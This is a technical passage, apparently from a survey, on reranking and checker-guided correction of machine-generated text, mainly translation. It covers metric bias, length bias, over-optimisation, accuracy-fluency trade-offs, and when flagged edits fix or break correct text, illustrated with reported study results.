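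| n | Expected best score | Shift in fluency (r = −0.2) | Shift in accuracy (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.21 | +0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.35 | +0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.50 | +1.00 |

A draft half a standard deviation below the mean is less fluent than 69% of the generator's drafts. If the correlation were +0.2, fluency would improve by the same amounts.

Accept/reject resampling with a score threshold causes a similar shift, but its size doesn't depend on the number of draws. If one draft in ten passes, the average passing score is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, nearly the same as the winning score in best-of-16. Fluency then falls by 0.35 standard deviations.

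The formula uses the correlation among drafts for a single task, because best-of-n never compares drafts from different tasks. It also assumes that the relation stays the same at the highest scores, which often fails. It measures the loss in standard deviations of the generator's drafts, so if the drafts are all about equally fluent, readers may not notice a loss of half a standard deviation.

### Length bias in translation metrics

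Researchers have measured such a bias for length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six QE metrics on professional translations from English into ten languages. Two, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, are models trained to predict human scores. The other four each use a language model to list the errors in a translation and a formula to turn the list into a score.

The researchers took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long. They scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on up to five. Professionals had revised the translations with the whole document in view, so the researchers treated them as error-free and expected an unbiased metric to give every passage about the same score.

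All six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments in every language. On a 100-point scale, the drop was 1.5 to 5.6 points for CometKiwi and 5.4 to 13.5 points for prompted Qwen3-8B. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, and a major error lowers it by 20. Small flaws that the revisers missed could explain some of the smaller drops, but they could hardly explain a drop of 13.5 points.

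These passages differ in content, whereas best-of-n compares drafts of the same text. To get closer to that comparison, the researchers had a language model rephrase translations and kept 1,759 pairs in which the two translations differed in length but both professional annotators judged them equal in quality. The table shows how often the shorter translation got the better score, counting ties as half.

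| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with a prompt | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with a prompt | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With roughly 900 pairs in each direction, values within about three points of 50% could be due to chance. The trained metrics therefore clearly favour shorter translations in some directions and hardly at all in others, while Gemini-2.5-Flash favours longer ones in both. Replacing a trained metric with a language-model judge may reverse the bias instead of removing it.

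Best-of-n can amplify even a 56% preference for shorter drafts. If score and length are jointly normal with a correlation of −0.2, the value in the calculation above, the shorter of two drafts gets the better score 56.4% of the time, and best-of-16 would return drafts about a third of a standard deviation shorter than average. The real effect is probably smaller because ordinary drafts, unlike the annotators' pairs, also differ in quality, which affects their scores too.

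The researchers traced the loss of points on long passages to the training data of MetricX-24 QE, in which long translations without errors are rare. Longer texts do tend to contain more errors, but the model learned to predict errors from length itself. A larger model did not help; among three sizes of MetricX-24, the largest favoured shorter translations from English 54.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the smallest.

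To test this explanation, the researchers trained a version of the metric that predicts errors per unit of length, then multiplied its prediction by the length. The distribution of its scores was much closer to that of human scores at every length, and scores fell less as passages grew beyond three segments. Its agreement with human ratings on standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original's. This is good evidence about the cause for one metric, but because the test used passages of increasing length, it doesn't show whether the same training would also remove the preference between paraphrases.

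Selection also seems to improve long texts less. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a QE metric called SLIDE to choose the best of 32 translations of each document. Scores on another automatic metric, BLEURT, rose by 5.09 points overall but only 2.34 on the longest documents. Length bias may contribute. Another likely reason is that good and bad sentences average out in a long draft, so drafts differ less in overall quality.

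### What human readers found

All these gains are in automatic scores, which human readers do not always agree with. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model, and used various metrics to choose one. Some were QE metrics. Others need a reference translation, so for these the researchers scored each draft against the other drafts and kept the one with the best average score, a method called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

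Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same rater marked all the translations of a given segment. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases the result was significantly worse, including translations into Malayalam chosen with MetricX-QE and translations into Swahili chosen with AfriCOMET-QE. Yet other neural metrics, not used for the selection, scored these translations significantly higher than the greedy ones.

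The researchers call this metric bias. When a system uses a metric to choose texts, that metric overrates the chosen texts. Similar metrics do too, so evaluating with a second metric is not enough.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured the distortion more closely in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They drew 20 Chinese translations of each English text and used MBR decoding with the metric COMET to choose one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 for greedy decoding to 88.4, a gain that would ordinarily mean people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 44.5 to 40.2. This fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good translation can differ from the human one, but the researchers found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings.

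For about 63% of the texts, COMET and a measure of overlap still agreed on whether the chosen translation was better or worse than the greedy one, so the disagreement came from a minority. Selecting with language-model judges caused the same problem. Using the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.6 to 80.8.

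The effect also appears in WMT, the main annual machine-translation contest. For the 2025 contest, Tan and Monz (*Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation*, 2025) drew 512 Chinese translations of each Japanese paragraph from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and kept the one with the best average rank on three QE metrics. Their system ranked 4th of 41 on automatic scores, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, but human raters ranked it between 8th and 13th, below both of those models.

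The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that automatic rankings may favour systems that choose among candidates with QE or MBR. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system that came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human raters. That gap alone doesn't show that selection was the cause. Tan and Monz's result doesn't show that selection did harm either, because human raters did not compare their system with the same model without selection.

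An ensemble of metrics did better in Kovacs and colleagues' experiment. Each metric ranked the 128 drafts, and the system kept the one with the best average rank. The most successful ensemble beat greedy decoding significantly and was the best system tested in five of the six language pairs, probably because different metrics overrate different bad translations. This ensemble also included simple measures of how many words or letters a draft shares with the other drafts. These measures favor agreement, which also helped in the experiment on news summaries. Tan and Monz's ensemble used three neural QE models, which are more likely to share weaknesses.

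### Why other tests found large gains

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, seem to contradict Kovacs and colleagues. They used one small QE metric, CometKiwi-22, to choose among 1,024 Japanese translations of each English segment. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments from 0 to 100 for each size of Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size (billion parameters) | One draft | Best of 1,024 |
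|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Human translations scored 73.5. Fifty segments are few, but every model improved, and the three smallest gained the most.

The difference is at least partly due to the baselines. Tan and colleagues compared the chosen translation with a single random draft at temperature 1.0, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding. A random draft is usually worse than a greedy one, especially from a small model, so some of the gains in the table only recover what random sampling lost. Kovacs and colleagues' chosen drafts showed a gain only if they more than made up this loss. Their comparison is more useful for a system that would otherwise return a greedy draft.

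The quality of the generator also affects how well selection works. Even a crude metric can reject the worst of a weak model's drafts because they differ greatly, but when all the drafts are good, the metric has to detect small differences. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, using human ratings from the 2025 contest. For each of about 200 texts per language pair, they checked how often each metric chose the translation with the highest human rating from among eight produced by different systems.

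The QE metrics picked the best of the eight translations 14–18% of the time for English into Chinese and 11–18% of the time for English into Russian. Guessing would pick it 12.5% of the time. The metrics' rankings also had almost no correlation with the human rankings, at most 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The weak correlation is a stronger sign of failure than the low hit rates, because a metric that picks the second best of eight similar translations does little harm.

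Language models that compared two translations at a time did better. The strongest judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, found the best translation about 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian, with correlations of up to 0.23 and 0.31. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, which takes 56 calls for eight translations, and the translation with the best win-loss record ranked first. Using both orders matters because swapping the two translations led to inconsistent verdicts about half the time with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 10–14% of the time with Gemini-3.5-Flash.

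### When the score rises and the text gets worse

In the joint normal model, the chosen draft keeps getting more accurate as n grows. If the checker overrates some bad drafts, however, accuracy can eventually fall, as in the earlier example where most of the 10s went to wrong drafts. Selecting so strongly by a score that quality falls while the score keeps rising is usually called over-optimisation.

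Tan and colleagues found a clear case in English-to-Icelandic translation, where the models had seen much less text in the target language. With more candidates, all the neural metrics rose steadily, including those that compared the output with a human translation, but the overlap measures BLEU and ChrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. The chosen translations often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, and neither the QE metric nor the neural metrics used for evaluation penalised this enough.

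A lower score on one measure does not always mean the text is worse. For the languages with plentiful data, BLEU and ChrF++ also declined slightly beyond 16 to 32 candidates, yet human raters preferred the best of 1,024 Japanese translations to a single draft. They did not rate translations chosen from intermediate numbers of candidates, so quality could have peaked earlier. In the Icelandic case, the stray foreign words show a real fault in the translations.

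A similar problem occurs in mathematics when a checker guides the search for a solution. According to *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, guided search beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind it with many. The checkers misranked candidates and sometimes discarded every path that led to a correct answer. The problem was worse on hard questions and on questions unlike the training data.

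### Whether accuracy or fluency suffers

Accuracy and fluency can improve together, up to a point. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) studied this limit mathematically in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*. They define a translation system as perfectly natural if its output as a whole has the same distribution as text originally written in the target language. Accuracy is how well each translation matches the meaning of its source or reference, according to some metric. They prove that the highest accuracy any system can reach never increases as the minimum naturalness required of it rises. If the measure of distance between distributions is convex, the curve relating the two also bends so that, near its ends, a small gain in one requires giving up more and more of the other.

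A system well below the curve can improve both qualities at once, but a system near it can improve one only by worsening the other. This would explain why optimising a system for an accuracy metric often makes its output more natural at first and less natural later.

The paper's example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. A metric that rewards every preserved detail would score the second version higher.

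The definition of naturalness also applies to the plain and fuller drafts described earlier. Each accepted draft may read well, but if the generator's original mix of drafts matched ordinary writing, the accepted drafts as a group are plainer than ordinary writing. A reader who judges one text at a time would not notice this.

The theory doesn't predict which quality selecting by a given metric will reduce. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter et al., 2025) examined pairs of translation systems in which human annotators had found one more accurate and the other more fluent. Such conflicts made up 26–33% of all pairs. MetricX-24 QE gave the better score to the more accurate system in 66% of these conflicting pairs, and CometKiwi 22 did so in 72%.

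They also compared translations of the same segment that differed in accuracy or fluency, but not both. For each penalty point from the annotators, the MetricX-24 QE score changed by an average of 0.30 when the difference was in accuracy and 0.21 when it was in fluency. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deliberately inserted errors. Selecting translations by a QE metric should therefore protect accuracy but let fluency decline.

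Kovacs and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Selecting by a single metric generally improved fluency in languages with plentiful data but reduced accuracy in most language pairs. For Chinese user reviews translated into English, selecting with MetricX-QE lowered the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.18 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.20. In English-to-German news, however, both penalties rose, from 0.38 to 0.77 for fluency and from 0.65 to 2.14 for accuracy. These breakdowns rest on few texts, but they are enough to show that selection does not always reduce fluency.

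In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese source says that the seller has not sent it yet but can in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a smooth English translation that said the item was out of stock. The greedy translation was slightly awkward but correct.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding loses accuracy because metrics such as MetricX compare the drafts with one another without using the source, so invented content that appears in many drafts gets a high score. This can't be the whole explanation, since selecting with MetricX-QE, which does use the source, also gave less accurate translations.

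A more general explanation is that picking the best of 128 drafts rejects those with errors the metric can detect, whether in accuracy or fluency, so the errors in the winner are mostly ones it misses. The metric's average sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to the winner's quality. A fluent mistranslation is probably harder to detect than a clumsy phrase. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that QE models rely heavily on a translation's fluency and too little on whether it matches the source.

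The effect of selection also depends on how accurate and fluent the generator's text already is. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that leading machine translations were more accurate than a human reference but less fluent. In Kovacs and colleagues' study, by contrast, raters found greedy translations more fluent than the human references. A generator that is already accurate but stiff has little to gain from a checker that mainly rewards accuracy. The kind of text also affects whether accuracy or fluency matters more, since readers of a novel or a social media post may accept a small inaccuracy more readily than stilted prose.

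### Correct edits that make an awkward sentence

Selection can also work on parts of a text. In grammar correction, several systems may each propose edits to a sentence, and a combining program decides which to keep. In *System Combination via Quality Estimation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Qorib and Ng (2023) compared their own checker, GRECO, which scores the whole corrected sentence, with ESC and EditScorer, which score each edit separately. Since k compatible edits can produce 2^k different sentences, Qorib and Ng's method considers the edits one at a time and keeps the 16 highest-scoring versions at each step.

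On one standard test, about 87% of the edits made by ESC and 88% of those made by EditScorer, which both score edits separately, were right, compared with 80% of GRECO's. GRECO made more of the edits that were needed (66%, against 61% and 59%), but it scored lower on F0.5, which gives more weight to precision than to recall (76.8, against 79.9 and 80.1). GRECO's sentences were more fluent, though, judging by their perplexity under GPT-2 on a development set. The researchers concluded from the output that ESC and EditScorer give so much weight to choosing correct edits that the resulting sentence can be unnatural. An edit may be right in the sentence produced by the system that proposed it but fit badly with an edit from another system.

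Adding two signals to GRECO, the number of systems that proposed each edit and ESC's scores, raised F0.5 to 80.5. It also made the sentences less fluent, though they were still more fluent than those of ESC or EditScorer. The trade-off therefore depends partly on design, and a better combination of signals can improve both F0.5 and fluency. Fluency was measured only by perplexity, so human ratings would make this finding more secure.

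Four other checkers did badly in the same search. The best of them reached 69.7, while the best single correction system scored 72.7 without any combining. One of the four was GPT-2, which scores only how predictable a sentence is. Choosing edits for fluency alone made the corrections less accurate, and the score was 67.4.

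## Rewriting what the checker flags

Guided correction changes a draft instead of choosing between drafts, so the result can be better than anything the generator wrote on its own. It can also be worse than the original, because a false alarm can lead to an edit that makes a correct passage wrong.

### The procedure

A typical system works through a draft as follows:

1. Split the draft into parts small enough to check, such as sentences, single factual claims or steps in a calculation.
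2. Run the checker on each part.
3. For each flagged part, choose an action: delete it, replace it with text from the source, have a model rewrite it, or prompt the generator again with the checker's finding.
4. Check the new text.
5. Keep the edit if the new text passes. Otherwise try another action or go back to the original.

The choice of action depends on what the checker can provide.

| Action | What it needs | Main risk |
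|---|---|---|
| Delete | the location of the error | losing correct information |
| Replace with source text | the location and a matching passage in the source | a true sentence that doesn't fit |
| Rewrite | the location, and preferably the reason or the correct value | a new error |
| Prompt again | at least a verdict, and preferably the reason or the correct value | changes to parts that had no flag |

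The system can't correct a part of an answer that its first step fails to extract. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, used text patterns to find chemical formulas in models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but it wrote the numbers as subscript characters, which the patterns could not read. So the checker caught almost none of the errors, and the error rate stayed the same.

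Step 4 usually uses the same checker that flagged the original text, so it can miss the same kinds of error in the rewrite. The system needs a default for when no edit passes. It makes sense to keep the original text if most flags are false alarms and to delete it if most are correct.

### The error rate after one pass

Let e0 be the share of parts that are wrong before correction, d the checker's recall, and φ its false-alarm rate. Repair success, r, is the chance that a wrong, flagged part is right after the edit. The break rate, b, is the chance that a correct but flagged part is wrong after the edit. (The formula for flag precision used r for recall and b for the share of bad drafts.)

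A wrong part becomes right only if the checker flags it and the edit fixes it, which has probability d·r. A correct part becomes wrong only if the checker flags it and the edit breaks it, which has probability φ·b. The share of wrong parts after one pass is therefore

e1 = e0(1 − d·r) + (1 − e0)·φ·b

Polat and colleagues derive this identity using different symbols. It is exact if all the rates come from the same set of parts. It covers only parts that are clearly right or wrong both before and after the edit, so it excludes deleted parts.

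Take the checker from the earlier worked example, with d = 0.85 and φ = 0.1, and suppose r = 0.7 and b = 0.2.

| Errors before | Fixed | Newly broken | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.9 points | 1.6 points | 9.7% |
| 5% | 3.0 points | 1.9 points | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.6 points | 2.0 points | 2.4% |

The same system halves the errors in a poor text and more than doubles them in a good one. The reason is the base-rate effect on flag precision. If π is the share of flagged parts that are wrong, correction fixes π·r of the flagged parts and breaks (1 − π)·b of them. It lowers the error rate only if the first number is larger, which means

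flag precision > b / (b + r)

In the example, the break-even precision is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. The checker's flag precision is 68% when 20% of the parts are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are. It reaches 22% when about 3.3% of the parts are wrong, so leaving the text alone is better below that error rate.

If all the rates stayed the same, repeated passes would move every text towards an error rate of 3.3%, whether it started above or below that. Real systems probably do worse in later passes, because the remaining errors are mostly ones the checker misses or the editor can't fix, and each false alarm gives the editor another chance to introduce an error.

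The break-even formula gives equal weight to breaking a part and fixing one. If a new error does three times as much harm as an old one, b should be tripled, which raises the break-even precision in the example to 46%.

### Corrections that include the right answer

Polat and colleagues tested correction with a checker that had access to the correct values. They asked four models 528 questions about molecules and crystals and compared the claims in the answers with databases such as PubChem. When a claim conflicted with the database, the system gave the model the reference value and had it answer again.

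Errors in molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4%. The checker caught 82% of the wrong formulas, and the model corrected 97% of those. Ignoring newly broken answers, the identity gives a remaining error rate of 4.5%. Across different kinds of claim, the model corrected between 80% and 97% of the errors the checker caught, but the share caught ranged from 19% to 94%. Most of the difference in benefit therefore came from the share of errors caught.

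The table compares answers before and after correction. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and the space group describes a crystal's symmetry.

| Claim | Errors before | Flag precision | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 22% | 51% | 86 | 6 |
| Formation energy | 31% | 55% | 45 | 18 |
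| Space group | 6% | 20% | 5 | 7 |

The researchers measured flag precision on saved answers, but the models wrote new answers for the correction runs, so some of the changes are due to chance. The difference between 5 and 7 is too small to show that correction made the space-group answers worse. But it fits the identity, which predicts that when errors are rare and most flags are wrong, correction can fix few answers and can break about as many.

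Catching more errors doesn't help if the checker doesn't supply the correct answer. For formation energies, a second checker flagged a value when the model's repeated answers disagreed. Adding it raised recall from 19% to about 95%, but the error rate did not fall. Only 46% of the flagged answers became correct when the model tried again, because it often replaced one wrong guess with another. The second checker also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and only 28% of its flags on that model marked actual errors. At that precision, correction helps only if repair success is at least 2.6 times the break rate.

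A reference value can also cause errors if it is wrong or measures something slightly different. The database's band gaps, which describe how well a material conducts electricity, came from calculations that tend to be 1–2 electronvolts too low, while the models gave experimental values. A simple comparison flagged 116 band gaps, of which 107 were correct. Replacing those 107 with the database's values would have made them all wrong by the experimental standard.

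Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all 35 physical constants right on their own, but after correction Claude got one wrong and GPT-5.5 got two wrong. The checker had wrongly flagged each of these answers because its reference data used an outdated convention for one constant. The losses disappeared once the researchers updated it. A model that readily accepts the checker's value has high repair success when the value is right and a high break rate when it is wrong.

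The effect of a correction also depends on whether the flagged claim affects the final answer. In 52 further tasks, such as calculating the mass of a molecule from its formula, correcting only the chemical facts changed accuracy from 83% to 80%, which is within the range of chance. An audit of 205 flags found that 203 were on claims that did not affect the answer. Of the answers that had been correct, 8% became wrong. Accuracy rose to 90% when the researchers added a check on the final quantity.

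### Flags without an answer

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025), correction fixes few errors but does almost no harm. The generator is a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and the checker is a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The researchers trained the probe on three-digit additions, then ran it on 685 steps from word problems that require only addition. It flagged 200 steps, and 178 of them were wrong, a flag precision of 89%.

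For each flagged step, the system added a short message such as "That step looks suspicious", then repeated the equation up to the equals sign so that the model would recalculate the result. The table shows the results for five kinds of message.

| Message | Wrong steps fixed (of 178) | Correct steps preserved (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| Neutral | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| Specific | 18 (10.1%) | 22 |
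| Stronger | 16 (9.0%) | 21 |
| Detailed | 11 (6.2%) | 22 |

With stronger wording, which told the model that the step was definitely wrong, the model fixed fewer errors and made one correct step wrong. The differences between messages are small, though, and one such case is weak evidence.

Low repair success is not surprising here, since the same model redid the same sum without being given the answer. The model's tendency to repeat its answers also explains why the correct steps survived. Twenty-two correct steps are too few to rule out a break rate of around 13%, slightly higher than the repair success rate. Even at that break rate, correction would break even at a precision of about 52%, well below the measured 89%. Correction therefore almost certainly helped, but it left nearly nine out of ten flagged errors in place.

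Asking a model to review its own work without a separate checker can introduce more errors than it fixes. When Polat and colleagues had models criticise and revise the formation energies they had given, the models corrected 35 wrong values but made 55 correct ones wrong, and the error rate rose from 31% to 38%. Having the models plan and answer separate verification questions before revising did not help much either.

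A checker can give a reason for its flag even without access to the correct answer. In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025) used a small model, Phi-3, to turn word problems into equations. Rules learned from a small set of labelled examples flagged suspicious results, such as those with an unusual number of equations or high disagreement between repeated attempts. The system then sent a second model the problem, the equations, the broken rule and a suggestion, such as reducing the number of equations.

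On DRAW-1K, a set of algebra problems, Phi-3 alone was right 75.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 85.7% when GPT-4o corrected the 36% of answers that the rules flagged. Prompts that included the specific rule or suggestion worked better than a fixed message. A setting in the rule-learning step limited how many correct answers the rules could flag. Raising this limit caught more errors but also produced more false alarms.

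False alarms did little harm in this system because revision rarely made correct answers wrong. The corrector, GPT-4o, was much stronger than the generator and solved 91.6% of the problems on its own. Another method, which asked GPT-4o to revise every answer, reached 91.4%, so accuracy alone gave no reason to revise selectively. The rules mainly saved calls to the expensive model. These results might not hold if the generator and corrector were about equally good.

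### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares three actions on the same texts, using the RAGTruth collection and its human annotations. A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers. Annotators had found errors in 740 of the flagged answers and none in the other 176. The detector missed 203 answers with errors, which the system never tried to repair.

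The system split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims using fixed rules. A second checker, Qwen-2.5-32B with a prompt, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 50% went to one of three repair methods:

- **Deletion** removed every flagged claim.
- **Source text** replaced the claim with the most similar fragment of the source, or deleted the claim if the fragment failed a check.
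- **Rewriting** asked a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to rewrite the claim. If the rewrite failed the check, the system tried source text and then deletion.

The check rejected new text that contained numbers, dates or names missing from the source, and ran the second checker again. It was so strict that even the rewriting method deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims, more than half. The method rewrote 913 and replaced the other 459 with source text.

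One answer included the claim that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while the other two methods kept the prison term and dropped the date. Deletion could have done the same if the claim had been split further.

Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content.

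| Measure | Original | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Answers with an error, according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers with an error, according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers with an error, according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

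All three judges ranked deletion first and rewriting last, although the difference between source text and rewriting was not significant for Llama. Deletion cut the share of bad answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen but only 4 according to Gemma. Qwen had also chosen which claims to repair, so its larger figure may partly reflect consistency between its own judgments.

The judges were poor at recognising good answers. Of the 176 answers in which people had found no errors, Qwen passed 26%, Llama 22% and Gemma 2%. This makes the percentages in the table unreliable. It may also affect the ranking, because a judge that often flags correct claims is more likely to pass an answer with less text to flag, which favours deletion.

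Deletion has another advantage on this kind of test because it can't make a correct claim wrong. Even a checker that flagged claims at random would reduce the number of errors if the system deleted enough text. But deleting text loses information, which a count of errors doesn't measure.

Deletion had a considerable downside because many of the flags were wrong. The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims to the human annotations. The checker flagged 2,584 of them, and 1,035 of those overlapped a marked error, a precision of 40%. It caught 86% of the claims with marked errors. Deletion therefore removed about three claims that people had not marked for every two unsupported ones.

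One of the study's examples shows how a correction can damage a text without introducing a false statement. A restaurant description included a claim about a classy and casual ambience. The system found no support for part of that claim and replaced it with "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The new sentence is grammatical and comes from the source, so it passed the check, but it puts a complaint about the menu where the reader expects a description of the ambience. The study did not measure fluency, and its measures count the replacement as text kept.

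Deleting a sentence can cause similar problems if the next one begins with "she" or "this", and so can a rewrite that repeats something the answer already says. A checker that looks at one claim at a time can't detect these problems. Finding them requires reading the whole text after all the edits.

### Why the system edited most clean answers

The system also edited 147 (83.5%) of the 176 answers in which annotators had found no errors. Deletion left these answers with 75% of their text on average, and rewriting left them with 90%. Some of the edits may have removed errors that the annotators overlooked, but the data can't show how many.

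A high rate of needless editing is what one would expect from a large number of small checks. If a text has k correct claims and the checker wrongly flags each with probability φ, independently, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − φ)^k

The same arithmetic makes a strict filter reject long drafts. The checker flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 matched claims that had no marked error, a false-alarm rate of 27%. The answers averaged 8.7 claims, so the formula predicts that the system would edit 94% of clean answers.

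The measured rate is about ten points lower. A lower false-alarm rate on clean answers is probably not the main reason. Deletion removed an average of 2.69 claims from the clean answers it edited, or about 2.2 across all clean answers. If clean answers also averaged 8.7 claims, deletion removed 26% of their claims, nearly the same as the overall false-alarm rate.

More likely, the false alarms were unevenly spread, with several in some answers and none in others. Differences in length alone could have this effect. If half the answers had 4 claims and half had 13, the average would be nearly the same, but the formula would predict edits to 85% of them instead of 94%, because many of the short ones would go unedited. The share of claims the checker flagged also varied by task, at 50% in answers to questions but only 34% in summaries.

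A stricter threshold, flagging only claims with a probability of support below 10%, would have reduced the false-alarm rate to 19% and recall to 79%. But for an answer with 8.7 claims, all of them correct, the formula still gives an 84% chance of an edit. To leave nine out of ten such answers alone, the checker would have to flag no more than about 1.2% of correct claims.

Checking the whole answer first was much more effective. Of the 1,757 test answers without marked errors, the first detector passed 1,581, so these never went to the claim checker. The system edited only 8.4% of the 1,757. The first detector had wrongly flagged the 176 that did reach the claim checker, so they may have been unusually hard to recognise as correct.

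### Needless edits in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have studied this problem for years under the name over-correction. In automatic post-editing, a model corrects a translation using the source text. Many post-editing systems have no separate checker, so the same model also determines what needs to change.

Language models often change too much when they revise. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) had models revise drafts by human translators. The Gemma-4 models left only 6–8% of drafts unchanged and the Qwen3 models 1–3%, far less than a human editor did. The human editor was more likely to change drafts that were too literal, while the models were more likely to change freer ones. Both tendencies were weak, but they suggest that needless edits can make a translation stiffer as well as less accurate.

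*LangMark* (2025) tested several models on marketing texts that a specialised system had translated from English into seven languages. Each model saw 20 similar examples of human corrections and could leave a translation as it was. GPT-4o brought the translations closer to the human-corrected versions in six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the translations that needed changes, but it also edited more of those that didn't, which moved the translations further away in all seven languages. These are older models, and the score measures closeness only by overlap in letters with the human correction.

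One way to limit needless edits is to have one model find the errors and another fix only those. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to list the errors in product translations, with the location, type, severity and a suggested fix for each. A second model received this list and an "edit contract", which required it to make minimal changes and link each one to a listed error.

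Another method has Claude Opus 4.5 find and fix the errors in one step, instead of leaving the fixes to a separate editor. For English into Chinese, the score on COMET-22, a metric that uses a reference translation, rose from 87.8 to 88.7 with the one-step method and to 90.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a separate editor. On CometKiwi, a QE metric that uses no reference, the one-step method lowered the score from 81.6 to 79.6, while the separate editor raised it to 83.2. For German, only four of seven separate editors beat the one-step method on COMET-22.

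Most of the improvement came from giving the checker similar past translations, rather than from the edit contract. With the contract and a detailed description of error types but no past translations, the German score rose by only 0.2 points. Adding the translations increased the gain to 3.5 points. They probably showed which terms the company preferred, which is close to giving the editor the right answer. All these scores are automatic, so they may share the biases that affect selection by automatic metrics.

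It is also unclear how many errors remained. When the researchers asked seven models whether the corrected German translations needed another edit, the models flagged between 5% and 32% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had made the corrections, flagged the most. Without human labels, we can't tell whether it found real errors or raised false alarms. The choice of checker could therefore greatly change the number of rounds in a system that keeps editing until the checker finds nothing.

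### Protecting the words that pass

An instruction to make minimal changes works only if the editor follows it. In *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025) enforce the restriction while the editor generates its text. A word-level quality estimation (QE) model first labels every word of the translation as OK or BAD. The system then requires each unbroken run of OK words to appear in the corrected version. Grid beam search keeps several partial versions at once, tracks how many required words each contains, and returns the most probable complete version that contains them all.

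The researchers measured the results by translation edit rate (TER), which is roughly the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn a text into its human-corrected version, so a lower score is better.

| Version | German | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 19.06 | 47.43 | 22.93 |
| Ordinary post-editing | 18.91 | 21.48 | 19.39 |
| Post-editing with protected words | 18.26 | 19.62 | 17.95 |
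| Post-editing with perfect word labels | 17.74 | 19.43 | 17.31 |

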